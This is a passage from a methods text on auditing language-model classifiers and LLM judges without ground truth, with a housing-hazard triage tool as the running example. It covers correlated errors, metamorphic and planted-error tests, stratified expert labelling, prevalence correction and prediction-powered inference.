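High correlation is the other weak point, and simulations show it more clearly because the true values are known exactly. Zhang and Martinez simulated a tool much like the housing one, with a prevalence of 30%, a false-acceptance rate of 15%, a false-rejection rate of 10% and 250 items. The true sum of the two error rates was 25%. At a correlation of 0.5, they got the following estimates of that sum.

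| Runs per item | Standard model: average estimate | Standard model: intervals containing the truth | Beta-binomial: average estimate | Beta-binomial: intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.0% | 0% | 20.4% | 100%, where it could form one |
| 4 | 14.6% | 1% | 21.4% | 75% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 2% | 21.8% | 71% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 1% | 23.4% | 88% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 0% | 22.8% | 84% |

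With three runs, the beta-binomial model could not form an interval in about half of the simulated data sets. With five or more, it removed most of the bias when the correlation was lower. But at a correlation of 0.75, five runs gave an average estimate of 13.5% and intervals that contained the true value 58% of the time, and at 0.9 the model hardly improved on the standard one. The housing tool's correlation of 0.63 is between the lower level and 0.75, so its auditor should expect an estimate that is several points too low, with an interval that is wrong perhaps a third of the time. The simulations used a quicker method to compute intervals than the one used on the real judgements, so the two sets of coverage figures aren't strictly comparable.

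Even a well-behaved fit depends on assumptions that can't be fully tested from the verdicts. One is the shape of the beta distribution, and another is that errors repeat equally strongly in both classes. The housing tool violates both. Its correlation is about 0.7 among hazards and 0.6 among harmless letters. At correlations this high, a beta distribution produces more four-to-one splits than three-to-two splits, but the tool produced fewer four-to-one splits. Fitting the model to these splits could therefore give too low a correlation, which would again make the tool look better than it is.

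### Several models in place of several runs

If one model repeats its mistakes across runs, an auditor can compare answers from different models instead. This still requires errors to be independent, and errors from different models are only a little more independent than errors from repeated runs of one model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language-model judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors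 were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculates that the vote would have been right on about 94% if the judges had been independent. Established ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct labels. The panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on two more data sets, and the best single judge beat it on both.

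Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people were divided. If nine models all choose a reading that 45 out of 100 people chose, the method counts nine shared errors. Clearer cases might give a lower correlation. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of it, because allowing for how much people disagreed about each pair accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main data set. Kohli also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

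Using different models still adds more information than rerunning the same tool. At a correlation of 0.39, two models are worth 1.4 independent votes, the same as five runs of the housing tool, and three are worth 1.7. The limit is about 2.6 votes, however many models the auditor adds. The other models' verdicts can help to estimate the right answer on each letter, but only the tool is under audit, because it is the only model the council uses.

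Some methods model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics with one number for each judge's leaning toward a label and another for each pair of judges, which makes the two more or less likely to vote the same way. A method that assumes independence treats the votes of two nearly identical judges as separate evidence. In one of the paper's examples, with three judges, such a method gave the wrong label a probability close to 1 even though it used each judge's exact error rates.

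Agreement among judges can also provide information that a vote count misses. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe judges that each flag half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, so a single verdict gives no information about the case. However, the judges tend to vote together on positive cases and not on negative ones. With enough judges, a rule based on how lopsided the vote is classifies almost every case correctly, while a rule that assumes independence can do no better than always choosing the more common class. Their method beat the classical methods on three real data sets with six judge models.

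The model has many unknowns to estimate. If the couplings can differ between positive and negative cases, five judges have 31 unknowns for 31 free frequencies, and three judges have 13 for seven. The model also assumes that all dependence between judges comes from pairwise couplings. The verdicts alone can't establish that these couplings reflect shared mistakes rather than real differences between cases. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) estimates each judge's reliability from a few hundred ratings, but still assumes that judges are independent once the item's quality is known.

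*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ranks a panel's decisions by risk, which is easier than estimating an error rate. Its score combines how divided the panel is, how poorly the other judges predict each judge's confidence, and how much the verdicts change under different conditions. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the panel was wrong 34% of the time overall and 20% of the time on the half ranked safest. The ranking could help an officer choose which letters to read, but it can't supply an error rate, because the score measures departures from the panel's consensus, which may itself be wrong.

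### How little follows without outside information

All of these estimates depend on the auditor's assumptions. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show that if errors can depend on one another in any way, the prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%. This holds whether the verdicts come from one model asked many times, many models asked once, or many models asked many times.

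To prove this, suppose the tool's verdicts follow the same pattern on hazards as on harmless letters, and so give no information about which letters are hazards. Then the data are consistent with any prevalence of hazards. Assuming that the tool flags hazards at least as often as harmless letters doesn't rule this case out, because the two rates could be equal.

Information from outside does help. If sensitivity is at least A and specificity is at least B, then

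(flag rate + B − 1) ÷ B ≤ prevalence ≤ flag rate ÷ A

Suppose earlier checks showed that the housing tool's sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 85%. If it flags 30% of the letters, then between 18% and 38% of all the letters describe a hazard. This range is valid only if the earlier figures still apply to the present letters, but it does not depend on independence. Chen and colleagues also advise auditors to record which model gave which verdict. In an example with three models that labelled toxic comments, using each model's own accuracy produced a range about half as wide as counting votes did.

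### Swapping the order of two texts

Some tools compare texts instead of judging them one at a time. The council might ask such a tool which of two letters is more urgent, and then ask again with the letters in the opposite order. If the tool picks whichever letter is shown first both times, its two answers contradict each other.

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, turns such contradictions into an error rate. If every comparison goes wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, then

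share of contradictory pairs = 2e(1 − e)

This is the relation between disagreement and error described earlier, with the extra assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Li tested six models, now old, on sets of 100 texts that included advertising slogans, short poems and paragraphs of random words.

One result shows how much the extra assumption matters. When ChatGPT compared poems, it contradicted itself on 39% of pairs, which implies an error rate of 26.6% by the formula. Li also estimated the rate by ranking the poems by their wins and finding the value of e that would disturb a perfect ranking by the same amount. This gave 13.0%, which would produce contradictions on only 22.6% of pairs. Li takes the difference as a sign that the ranking method reflects errors better than the contradictions do, but it seems more likely that errors are not uniform. If the contradictions are mostly between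 poems of similar quality, they barely affect the ranking, and no single error rate can fit both figures.

Li also gives a version with separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second. Neither version can detect a preference that doesn't depend on the order of the texts. For example, a tool that always rates the longer letter as more urgent will pick the same letter in either order, so its estimated error rate is zero. The method also requires a right answer, which may not exist for poems and does not exist for random words.

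### Checks that use only logic

An audit can avoid assumptions about how errors arise if it only checks for failure instead of estimating error rates. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes an alarm that goes off only when, given the judges' verdicts, at least one judge must fall below a chosen standard.

For example, suppose the housing tool flags 120 of the 400 letters and a second model flags 280. The council wants each to classify correctly at least 80% of the letters that describe a hazard and at least 80% of those that don't. If H letters describe a hazard, a model that meets this standard must flag at least 0.8H letters and at most H + 0.2(400 − H). It can therefore flag 120 letters only if H is between 50 and 150, and 280 only if H is between 250 and 350. H can't be in both ranges, so at least one of the models falls short. The auditor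 can prove this without reading any letters, but can't tell from these counts which model falls short.

With more categories, a computer checks every possible set of totals for the answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel did this for two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of people, who had each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could choose the first answer, the second or a tie. One grader's totals were 5, 10 and 10, and the other's were 4, 18 and 3. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) reports that these totals would set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%. When other experts' votes were used as the answer key, the lowest accuracy on any category was 14%, so the alarm can miss failures much worse than those it proves.

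The method assumes only that a valid answer key exists. If experts could reasonably disagree about the letters, an alarm might mean that the question is unclear rather than that a model is bad. The method also relies on disagreement, so it can't detect errors when judges agree. The housing tool flags about 120 letters on every run, so comparing the totals would never set off the alarm, even if all 120 flags were wrong.

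## Testing with altered inputs and planted errors

The housing tool recommends no inspection for the warm-socket letter on every run, so rerunning it will never expose the mistake. The auditor can expose it by deleting the sentences about the warm socket and the smell of burning. The edited letter no longer describes anything dangerous, so the two versions should get different verdicts. The tool recommends no inspection for both, so one of the verdicts must be wrong. To conclude this, the auditor only needs to know that the deleted sentences should change the verdict, and doesn't need an expert's verdict on either version.

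Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It comes in several forms:

| Test | Change to the text | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | A different name, paragraph order or layout | The verdict changes |
| Must-change | The only hazard deleted from the letter | The verdict stays the same |
| Planted error | A hazard added to a harmless letter, or a false statement added to a note | The tool or the checker misses it |

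When a tool can give only two verdicts, a failed invariance or must-change test means that exactly one verdict in the pair is wrong. A pass proves much less, because both verdicts could be wrong.

Someone still has to decide which details should not affect the tool's answer. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) built 3,000 short decision cases and swapped details that it treated as irrelevant, such as "James Smith" for "Jamal Washington" and a credential from MIT for one from "State University". Hardly anyone would defend a verdict that depended on the name, but some employers would consider the university relevant. In the housing audit, changing the tenant's name is a fair test, but changing the address isn't, because the tool uses it to look up past repairs.

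### Separating an edit from run-to-run noise

A changed verdict after a name swap may have nothing to do with the name, since 8.4% of letters get a different verdict on a plain rerun. The auditor can measure both:

1. Run each original letter twice and count how often the two verdicts differ.
2. Change only the name, run the altered letter, and count how often its verdict differs from the first one on the original.
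3. Compare the two rates.

Suppose the verdicts differ in 9.4% of 400 name-swapped pairs and 8.4% of plain reruns. The gap of 1 percentage point, or four letters, has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +4 points. This is no evidence that the name has an effect, but it doesn't rule one out. If a report gave only the 9.4%, readers might take it as evidence of bias.

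Five runs of each version would cut the standard error to about 0.3 points, and the same 1-point gap would then be good evidence of an effect.

It is also worth rerunning the altered letters. Imagine that a new name raises the mould letter's chance of a flag from 62% to 90%. Runs on the two versions would differ 40% of the time, which is less than the 47% for reruns of the original, so the name would seem to have no effect. The altered letter simply gets steadier verdicts, with reruns that differ only 18% of the time. Comparing the 40% with the average of 47% and 18% exposes the effect. For two possible verdicts,

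disagreement between versions − average rerun disagreement = (change in flag probability)²

An average gap of 1 point across all the letters could mean that the name reverses the verdict on 1% of them, or that it shifts the flag probability by 10 points on every letter, up on some and down on others.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the gap. For each letter, the auditor pools the runs on both versions and randomly relabels them "original" and "altered", then recalculates the gap across all letters. The auditor repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) applies the same idea to whole texts, using similarity scores instead of verdicts.

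Even when changing a detail such as a name affects the answers more than rerunning does, that detail may still not be the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding colourful language, and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did. But in 12 of those 14, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a harmless paraphrase of similar size. In a separate test on 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time.

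On one of the three questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% when the paraphrase altered 60% of the text instead of 5%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that 100 descriptions are few and that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, both of which make a real effect harder to detect. A simpler control for the housing letters is to compare a swap to a name from another ethnic group with a swap to a different name from the same group.

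The model used to rewrite the text can also affect the result. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two models rewrite 1,000 complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles that suggested different ages, education levels and social backgrounds. For one system that chose remedies, the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint, while style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6%.

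Some rewrites also changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites, so the checkers disagreed widely. These changes probably don't explain most of the instability, because GPT-4o-mini gave different decisions about money on 5.0% of all pairs in the sample and on 4.7% of pairs in which both versions had passed the check. Changing a name by search and replace avoids accidental changes to the facts.

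### Which way the verdicts move

An edit can change many verdicts without making flags more or less common overall. To test for bias, the auditor has to compare how many letters lose a flag with how many gain one. For example, swapping names might change the verdict on 9.4% of letters. If 4.9% lose a flag and 4.5% gain one, the flag rate falls by only 0.4 points, well within the standard error of about 1.5 points. If 7.2% lose a flag and 2.2% gain one, it falls by 5 points, more than three standard errors.

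The total number of changed verdicts can look ordinary despite a large shift if the tool flags some of the original letters about half the time. When it flags an original exactly half the time, its verdict on the altered version will differ half the time whatever effect the new name has, even if the altered letter is never flagged. The effect shows only in the direction of the changes, which in that case all go from flagged to unflagged.

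In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) found both patterns in emergency medicine. They gave five models 9,346 case descriptions, each paired with a version in which the patient had the opposite gender and a matching first name, and asked how urgent each case was. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating on 43.8% of pairs, the most of the five, but it rated women as less urgent about as often as men (a ratio of 0.92 to 1). DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Rerun noise was 0.4%, but it was measured on only one model, so some of Nemotron's changes may have been noise.

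Priest's complaints show that a group average reveals little about individual cases. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or wealthier people received slightly more generous remedies, but the share awarded money never differed between groups by more than 0.5 percentage points. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions on whether to award money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

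### When the input should matter, but not that much

Some inputs should affect the output, and the auditor needs to know by how much. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied financial advice, which depends heavily on how much risk clients say they will accept. They used a US survey that asked the same people the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% of those who answered both times changed their answer.

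The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of each one's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model saw a household once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, with every other fact unchanged. The recommended share changed by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Running the same prompt twice changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

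The repeat test covered only the first 200 households. For those households, the risk answer moved the advice by 11.2 to 18.1 points, so the contrast is slightly larger when the same households are compared. The main averages also include households that gave the same answer both times. Among households whose answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. Rewording the prompt or setting the temperature to zero made little difference in checks on 100 households.

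This doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. Clients who become more willing to take risks should usually get more stocks, and the 2008 financial crisis, which fell between the two surveys, may have changed some clients' attitudes. But much of the change in people's answers was probably noise. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the advice would have moved between 2.4 and 3.3 times less if it had allowed for this noise. Their calculation assumes that a model responds to an answer it is told is very reliable as it would to the client's true attitude, and nobody can verify that. The measured movement of 10 to 16 points doesn't depend on this assumption.

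They also tried to make the advice less sensitive to mistakes in the risk answer. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable reduced how much the advice shifted, but it raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had refused to take any risk. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, it cut the shift caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the advice still followed changes that the client confirmed. The scripted replies were clearer than real clients' would be, so this is a best case.

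The housing auditor could run a similar test on messages from tenants who wrote twice about the same problem. If the tool often gives different verdicts for "some mould" on Monday and "quite a lot of mould" on Thursday, phoning the tenant might be more useful to the council than rerunning the tool.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. On 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges whose consistency they measured. But its verdict changed on 18.9% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. On JudgeBench, a harder set, its reliability was 0.979, and swapping the answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of the pairs.

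Both results can be true because a rerun keeps the answers in the same order. A judge biased towards the first answer will have the same bias on every run, so its verdicts agree across runs and the bias shows up only when the answers are swapped.

The reliability figure is still useful for judging how much of the 18.9% could be noise. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 means reruns disagree at most about 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of Qwen's changes must come from the order of the answers. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on a similar share of MT-Bench pairs, 18.1%, but its alpha was 0.888. Its reruns could therefore disagree up to about 7% of the time, and noise could explain more of its changes.

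Some judges did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the models might behave differently in normal use. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that stronger judges were less sensitive to order. On a set of 419 pairs, the rate of changed verdicts was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models.

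The housing tool reads one letter at a time, but its prompt has to list "inspect" and "no inspection" in some order. The auditor can reverse the two options, run the same letters again and check whether the flag rate changes by more than it does between identical runs.

### Changes that must matter

A tool that never flagged anything would pass every invariance test, so the auditor also needs edits that should change the verdict. For example, the auditor could take 50 letters that each plainly describe a single hazard and delete every mention of it. If the letters described two hazards, an unchanged verdict could be correct. Suppose the tool flags 42 of the originals and, after the edit, still flags six of those 42 but none of the other eight. The verdict stays the same in 14 pairs, eight because the tool missed the hazard in the original and six because it flagged the harmless edited version,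 so 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

Priest used such edits to check whether the facts of a complaint affected the systems' decisions. One version of each complaint added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the first version than for the second. In all three systems, the facts had at least 49 times as much effect as the largest difference between writing styles.

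A harder test is to remove the reasons the tool gave. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with language models that matched patients to clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. Depending on the model, the verdict changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who checked some of the edits found about 80% valid, which explains part of the shortfall. But even if none of the invalid edits changed a verdict, the best model would have changed its verdict for only about 81% of the valid ones. In the remaining cases, either the stated reasons were incomplete or they had not produced the rejection.

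The housing auditor could find the reason each note gives for an inspection and delete it from the letter. If the reason is damp and the tool still recommends an inspection after the mention of damp is deleted, someone should find out what else in the letter led to the recommendation.

### Planting errors

Planted errors let an auditor estimate how often a tool or a person catches a mistake. The auditor might add a child with asthma to 100 notes whose letters mention no such child, then count how many the officers notice. The method takes little work because the auditor already knows where the errors are, but it can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

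Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, examined a project that had planted 69 errors (47 fabrications and 22 omissions) in 47 artificial Japanese care reports. Reviewers finished 22 of the reports, which contained 31 planted errors. They confirmed 22 of these errors, rejected nine and added 79 others that they had identified themselves.

Reviewers accepted 22 of the 31 planted errors as errors (71%), and those 22 made up 22% of the 101 accepted errors. A scoring program would label these percentages precision and recall, respectively, but they don't measure how well a model finds errors, because the project had kept no output from any error-finding model for these reports.

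If the reviewers were right to reject nine of the 31 planted errors and add 79 others, scoring a detector against the original list would penalise it for correctly ignoring the nine and count any of the 79 it found as false alarms. Some of the reviewers' decisions may also be wrong, since only three of the 22 reports had two reviewers.

Chang and Zhu recommend hiding the planted errors from both the detector and the reviewers, and saving the detector's raw output even when it finds nothing. Reviewers should then judge every error it reports and follow a written procedure to search for the ones it missed. The auditor also needs a fixed rule for deciding when a reported error matches a planted one, and should not test on reports used to tune the prompt.

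### Why natural errors may be harder to catch

Even a well-run test measures only how well the tool catches the errors someone chose to plant. People tend to plant errors they can think of and to word them clearly. Suppose the auditor adds "There is a dangerous electrical fault in the bedroom" to 100 harmless letters and the tool flags 96 of them. The same tool might still miss a real letter about a warm socket on every run, because the tenant describes a smell and never uses the word "dangerous".

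Planted text can also stand out from its surroundings. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit with the neighbouring sentences. According to the paper, this should make the contradictions easier to find, yet the automated reviewers it tested still did poorly. A low score on planted errors is therefore more informative than a high one, which may only reflect how easy the errors were to spot.

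Absurd errors may be easier to catch than plausible ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. Most of the absurd insertions also used the same phrase, "dolphin choir".

The mix of errors can change the overall score even if the tool stays the same. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) planted errors in manuals for farm machinery. One fine-tuned version of its tool caught 88% of the changed units but only 30% of the weakened obligations, such as "must" softened to "should". It would catch 59% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 36% if nine in ten were weakened obligations. The mix also differed in the care reports, where 68% of the planted errors were fabrications, compared with 94% of those that reviewers added. An auditor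 should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of error, and combine the rates only with weights that reflect how common each kind is in real use.

One compromise is to make the tool produce its own errors. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares tests for detecting false statements by language models, calls such errors semi-natural and gives the example of withholding information a model needs to answer. The housing auditor could remove the second page of some letters, let the tool write its notes, and see whether officers with the complete letters notice what is missing or invented. The mistakes would be in the tool's own words, although omissions would be more common than in ordinary use.

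## Using a small set of expert labels

Planted errors show what a tool catches, but not how often it is wrong on ordinary letters. To measure that, experts have to give their own verdicts on some ordinary letters. Experts' time is expensive, so the auditor needs to choose the letters carefully and combine their verdicts with the unlabelled runs, which cost very little.

### A random sample first

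Suppose the auditor draws 200 letters at random from the council's post and runs the tool once on each. A surveyor reads the same letters, without seeing the tool's notes, and finds a hazard in 52 of them. The tool misses the hazard in eight of those letters and raises false alarms on 12 of the other 148, so 20 of its 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong.

The Wilson interval contains every error rate p that fits this result, meaning that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

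|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 20 errors in 200 letters, the 95% interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. This contains the tool's true error rate of 13%, which is higher than the 10% observed in the sample. The simpler textbook interval uses the observed share instead of p in the square root, so its width is zero when the sample contains no errors.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. A tool with a 3% error rate would get through 100 letters without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a clean sample of 100 does not rule out a rate of about 3%. To show that the tool misses fewer hazards than the council's limit of 2%, the auditor would need 149 letters with a hazard and no misses, which means labelling about 600 random letters.

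Showing that a bad tool fails takes far fewer expert labels than showing that a good one passes. Eight misses in 52 give an interval of 8% to 28% for the miss rate, and even the lower end is four times the limit. The 12 false alarms in 148 give an interval of 5% to 14%, so the sample doesn't show whether the tool meets the 13% limit for false alarms.

### Why the unanimous letters need labels too

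An auditor can use one label to score any number of runs. If the auditor runs the tool five times on the 200 labelled letters and finds 100 wrong verdicts out of 1,000, the estimated error rate is still 10%, but its standard error falls from 2.1 percentage points to 1.7.

Sorting the letters into strata, or groups, improves it again. The five runs agreed on 168 of the 200 letters and split on the other 32. The tool was wrong every time on seven of the 168, and wrong in 65 of the 160 runs on split letters. If the auditor knows from a large pile of unlabelled letters that 84% of the post gets unanimous verdicts, then

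error rate = 0.84 × 7/168 + 0.16 × 65/160 = 3.5% + 6.5% = 10%

Only the variation inside each group now adds to the uncertainty. The share of wrong runs has a variance of about 0.040 among the unanimous letters and 0.031 among the split ones, so

standard error = √(0.84² × 0.040/168 + 0.16² × 0.031/32) ≈ 1.4 points

Using the Wilson method for the unanimous group, which has only seven errors, gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 13.6%.

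The most precise design gives each group of letters labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here that means labeling 171 unanimous letters and 29 split ones, almost the same as a plain random sample. Spending most of the labels on split letters would be less precise, because the auditor already knows that each has between one and four wrong runs out of five. A unanimous letter has either none or five, and the auditor needs a label to find out which. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends Neyman allocation with a pilot to estimate the standard deviations and a minimum chance of selection for every case. In its simulations, giving every case the same chance produced a variance only 7.7% above the ideal.

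An auditor who labelled only the split letters would miss every consistent error. If the auditor assumed that the unanimous letters were all correct, the estimated error rate would be 6.5%, half the true rate.

Samples of difficult cases are misleading in the same way. The coder that Crayton tested had an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced set of responses, but only 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to include many hard ones. To estimate an error rate from such a sample, the auditor has to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a letter with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be picked.

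*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) shows how to check cases on which a model's runs agree. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known software vulnerability. Ding and Wu had a model check twice whether each task's description, patch and program versions were consistent with one another. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107. To check the agreed labels, Ding and Wu drew 90 of the 1,400 tasks, sampling the rarer categories more heavily, and had two reviewers examine each one without seeing the model's labels.

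The review changed two labels, or 2.2% of the sample. Both came from a category that the sample over-represented, and weighting by category size lowers the estimated error rate to 0.85%, or about 12 of the 1,400. The true rate could be higher. In the largest category, "no inconsistency found", the reviewers checked 40 of the 1,134 agreed tasks and found no errors. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 7.5%, which would mean 85 wrong labels in that category alone.

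### Correcting a flag rate

The council also wants to know how many letters describe hazards, so that it can hire enough inspectors. The tool's flag rate of 30% is not the answer, because it leaves out missed hazards and includes false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

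prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the surveyor's sample, the tool caught 44 of 52 hazards, a sensitivity of 85%, and left 136 of 148 harmless letters unflagged, a specificity of 92%. The correction gives

(0.30 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 28.6%

The true figure is 25%. The formula would have given exactly that with the tool's real sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 88%. The whole error therefore comes from the sample, mostly because it overstated the specificity by four percentage points.

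An honest interval has to include that kind of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how to calculate it when a model judges other models' answers. The squared standard error of the corrected prevalence, h, is approximately

[variance of the flag rate + (1 − h)² × spec × (1 − spec) ÷ m₀ + h² × sens × (1 − sens) ÷ m₁] ÷ (acceptance gap)²

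where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled letters without and with a hazard, here 148 and 52. If the auditor knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the flag rate from 400 letters with five runs each would put the prevalence between 23% and 34%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both widens this to between 21% and 36%. Dividing by the gap magnifies every error in the numerator, and a gap of 0.2 would magnify it five times.

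The surveyor found a hazard in 52 of 200 letters, which also gives a direct estimate of 26%. Its interval, 20% to 33%, is narrower than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than counting the same number of labels. Even if the model can judge unlimited unlabelled cases, sensitivity and specificity, when equal, must both be at least about 85%, and higher if the prevalence is far from one half. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier comparison, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. At the housing tool's true rates, the correction would be slightly less precise than counting, however many letters the tool read.

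So correcting a flag rate with labels from the same letters does little good. The correction becomes useful when new letters arrive and the council wants to reuse last season's labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses a model's predictions only to make estimates from the expert labels more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that the method's confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the model, so they hold even if its predictions are biased or inaccurate.

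Take the tool's error rate. A second model reads each letter with the tool's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is wrong. It does this for the 200 labelled letters and for 2,000 unlabelled ones. The estimate is

w × (average prediction on unlabelled letters) + average of (expert's answer − w × prediction) on labelled letters

where a wrong verdict counts as 1, a right one as 0, and w is a weight. In the original method w is 1. Say the second model marks 12% of the unlabelled verdicts as wrong. On the labelled letters it marks 18, or 9%, while the surveyor found 20, or 10%. The model is therefore one point too low where it can be checked, and the estimate is 12% + (10% − 9%) = 13%.

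The precision depends on how well the predictions match the labels letter by letter. If 13 of the model's 18 marks are correct, it has missed seven errors and wrongly marked five letters, and the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the labels alone. With a worse model, the result could be less precise than the labels alone, because the model's mistakes add noise to the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) removes this risk by choosing the weight w from the data. The best weight here is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 11.9% with a standard error of 1.7 points, as precise as labelling about 320 letters instead of 200. For a useless model, the best weight is zero, and the estimate is the plain average of the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the formula is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, because the second term subtracts, on average,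 whatever the first adds.

This cancellation requires the labelled and unlabelled letters to come from the same population, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction allows the prevalence to differ between them.

| Method | What must hold | If the share of hazards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the labels | Labelled letters are a random sample of the letters in question | Biased |
| Prediction-powered inference | The same | Biased |
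| Rogan-Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets | Still valid |

Suppose the council labelled letters in winter, when 25% described hazards and the tool flagged 30%. In summer only 10% describe hazards, and the tool, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, flags 19.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 10%. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1, using the tool's flags as the predictions, subtracts the tool's winter excess of five percentage points and gives 14.2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and therefore prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction. But if the auditor can label a fresh random sample each season, the problem doesn't arise, and prediction-powered inference makes weaker assumptions.

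### When error rates do not carry over

Reusing sensitivity and specificity assumes that the tool treats a hazard the same way wherever the letter comes from. This assumption can fail even if the tool hasn't changed.

Say the tool catches 90% of damp hazards but only 60% of electrical ones. Where four hazards in five are damp, its sensitivity is 84%. In a district of old tower blocks where half of them are electrical, it is 75%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives the exact error, with a large enough sample, from carrying the first figure into the second district:

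bias = [h × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − h) × (old specificity − new specificity)] ÷ old acceptance gap

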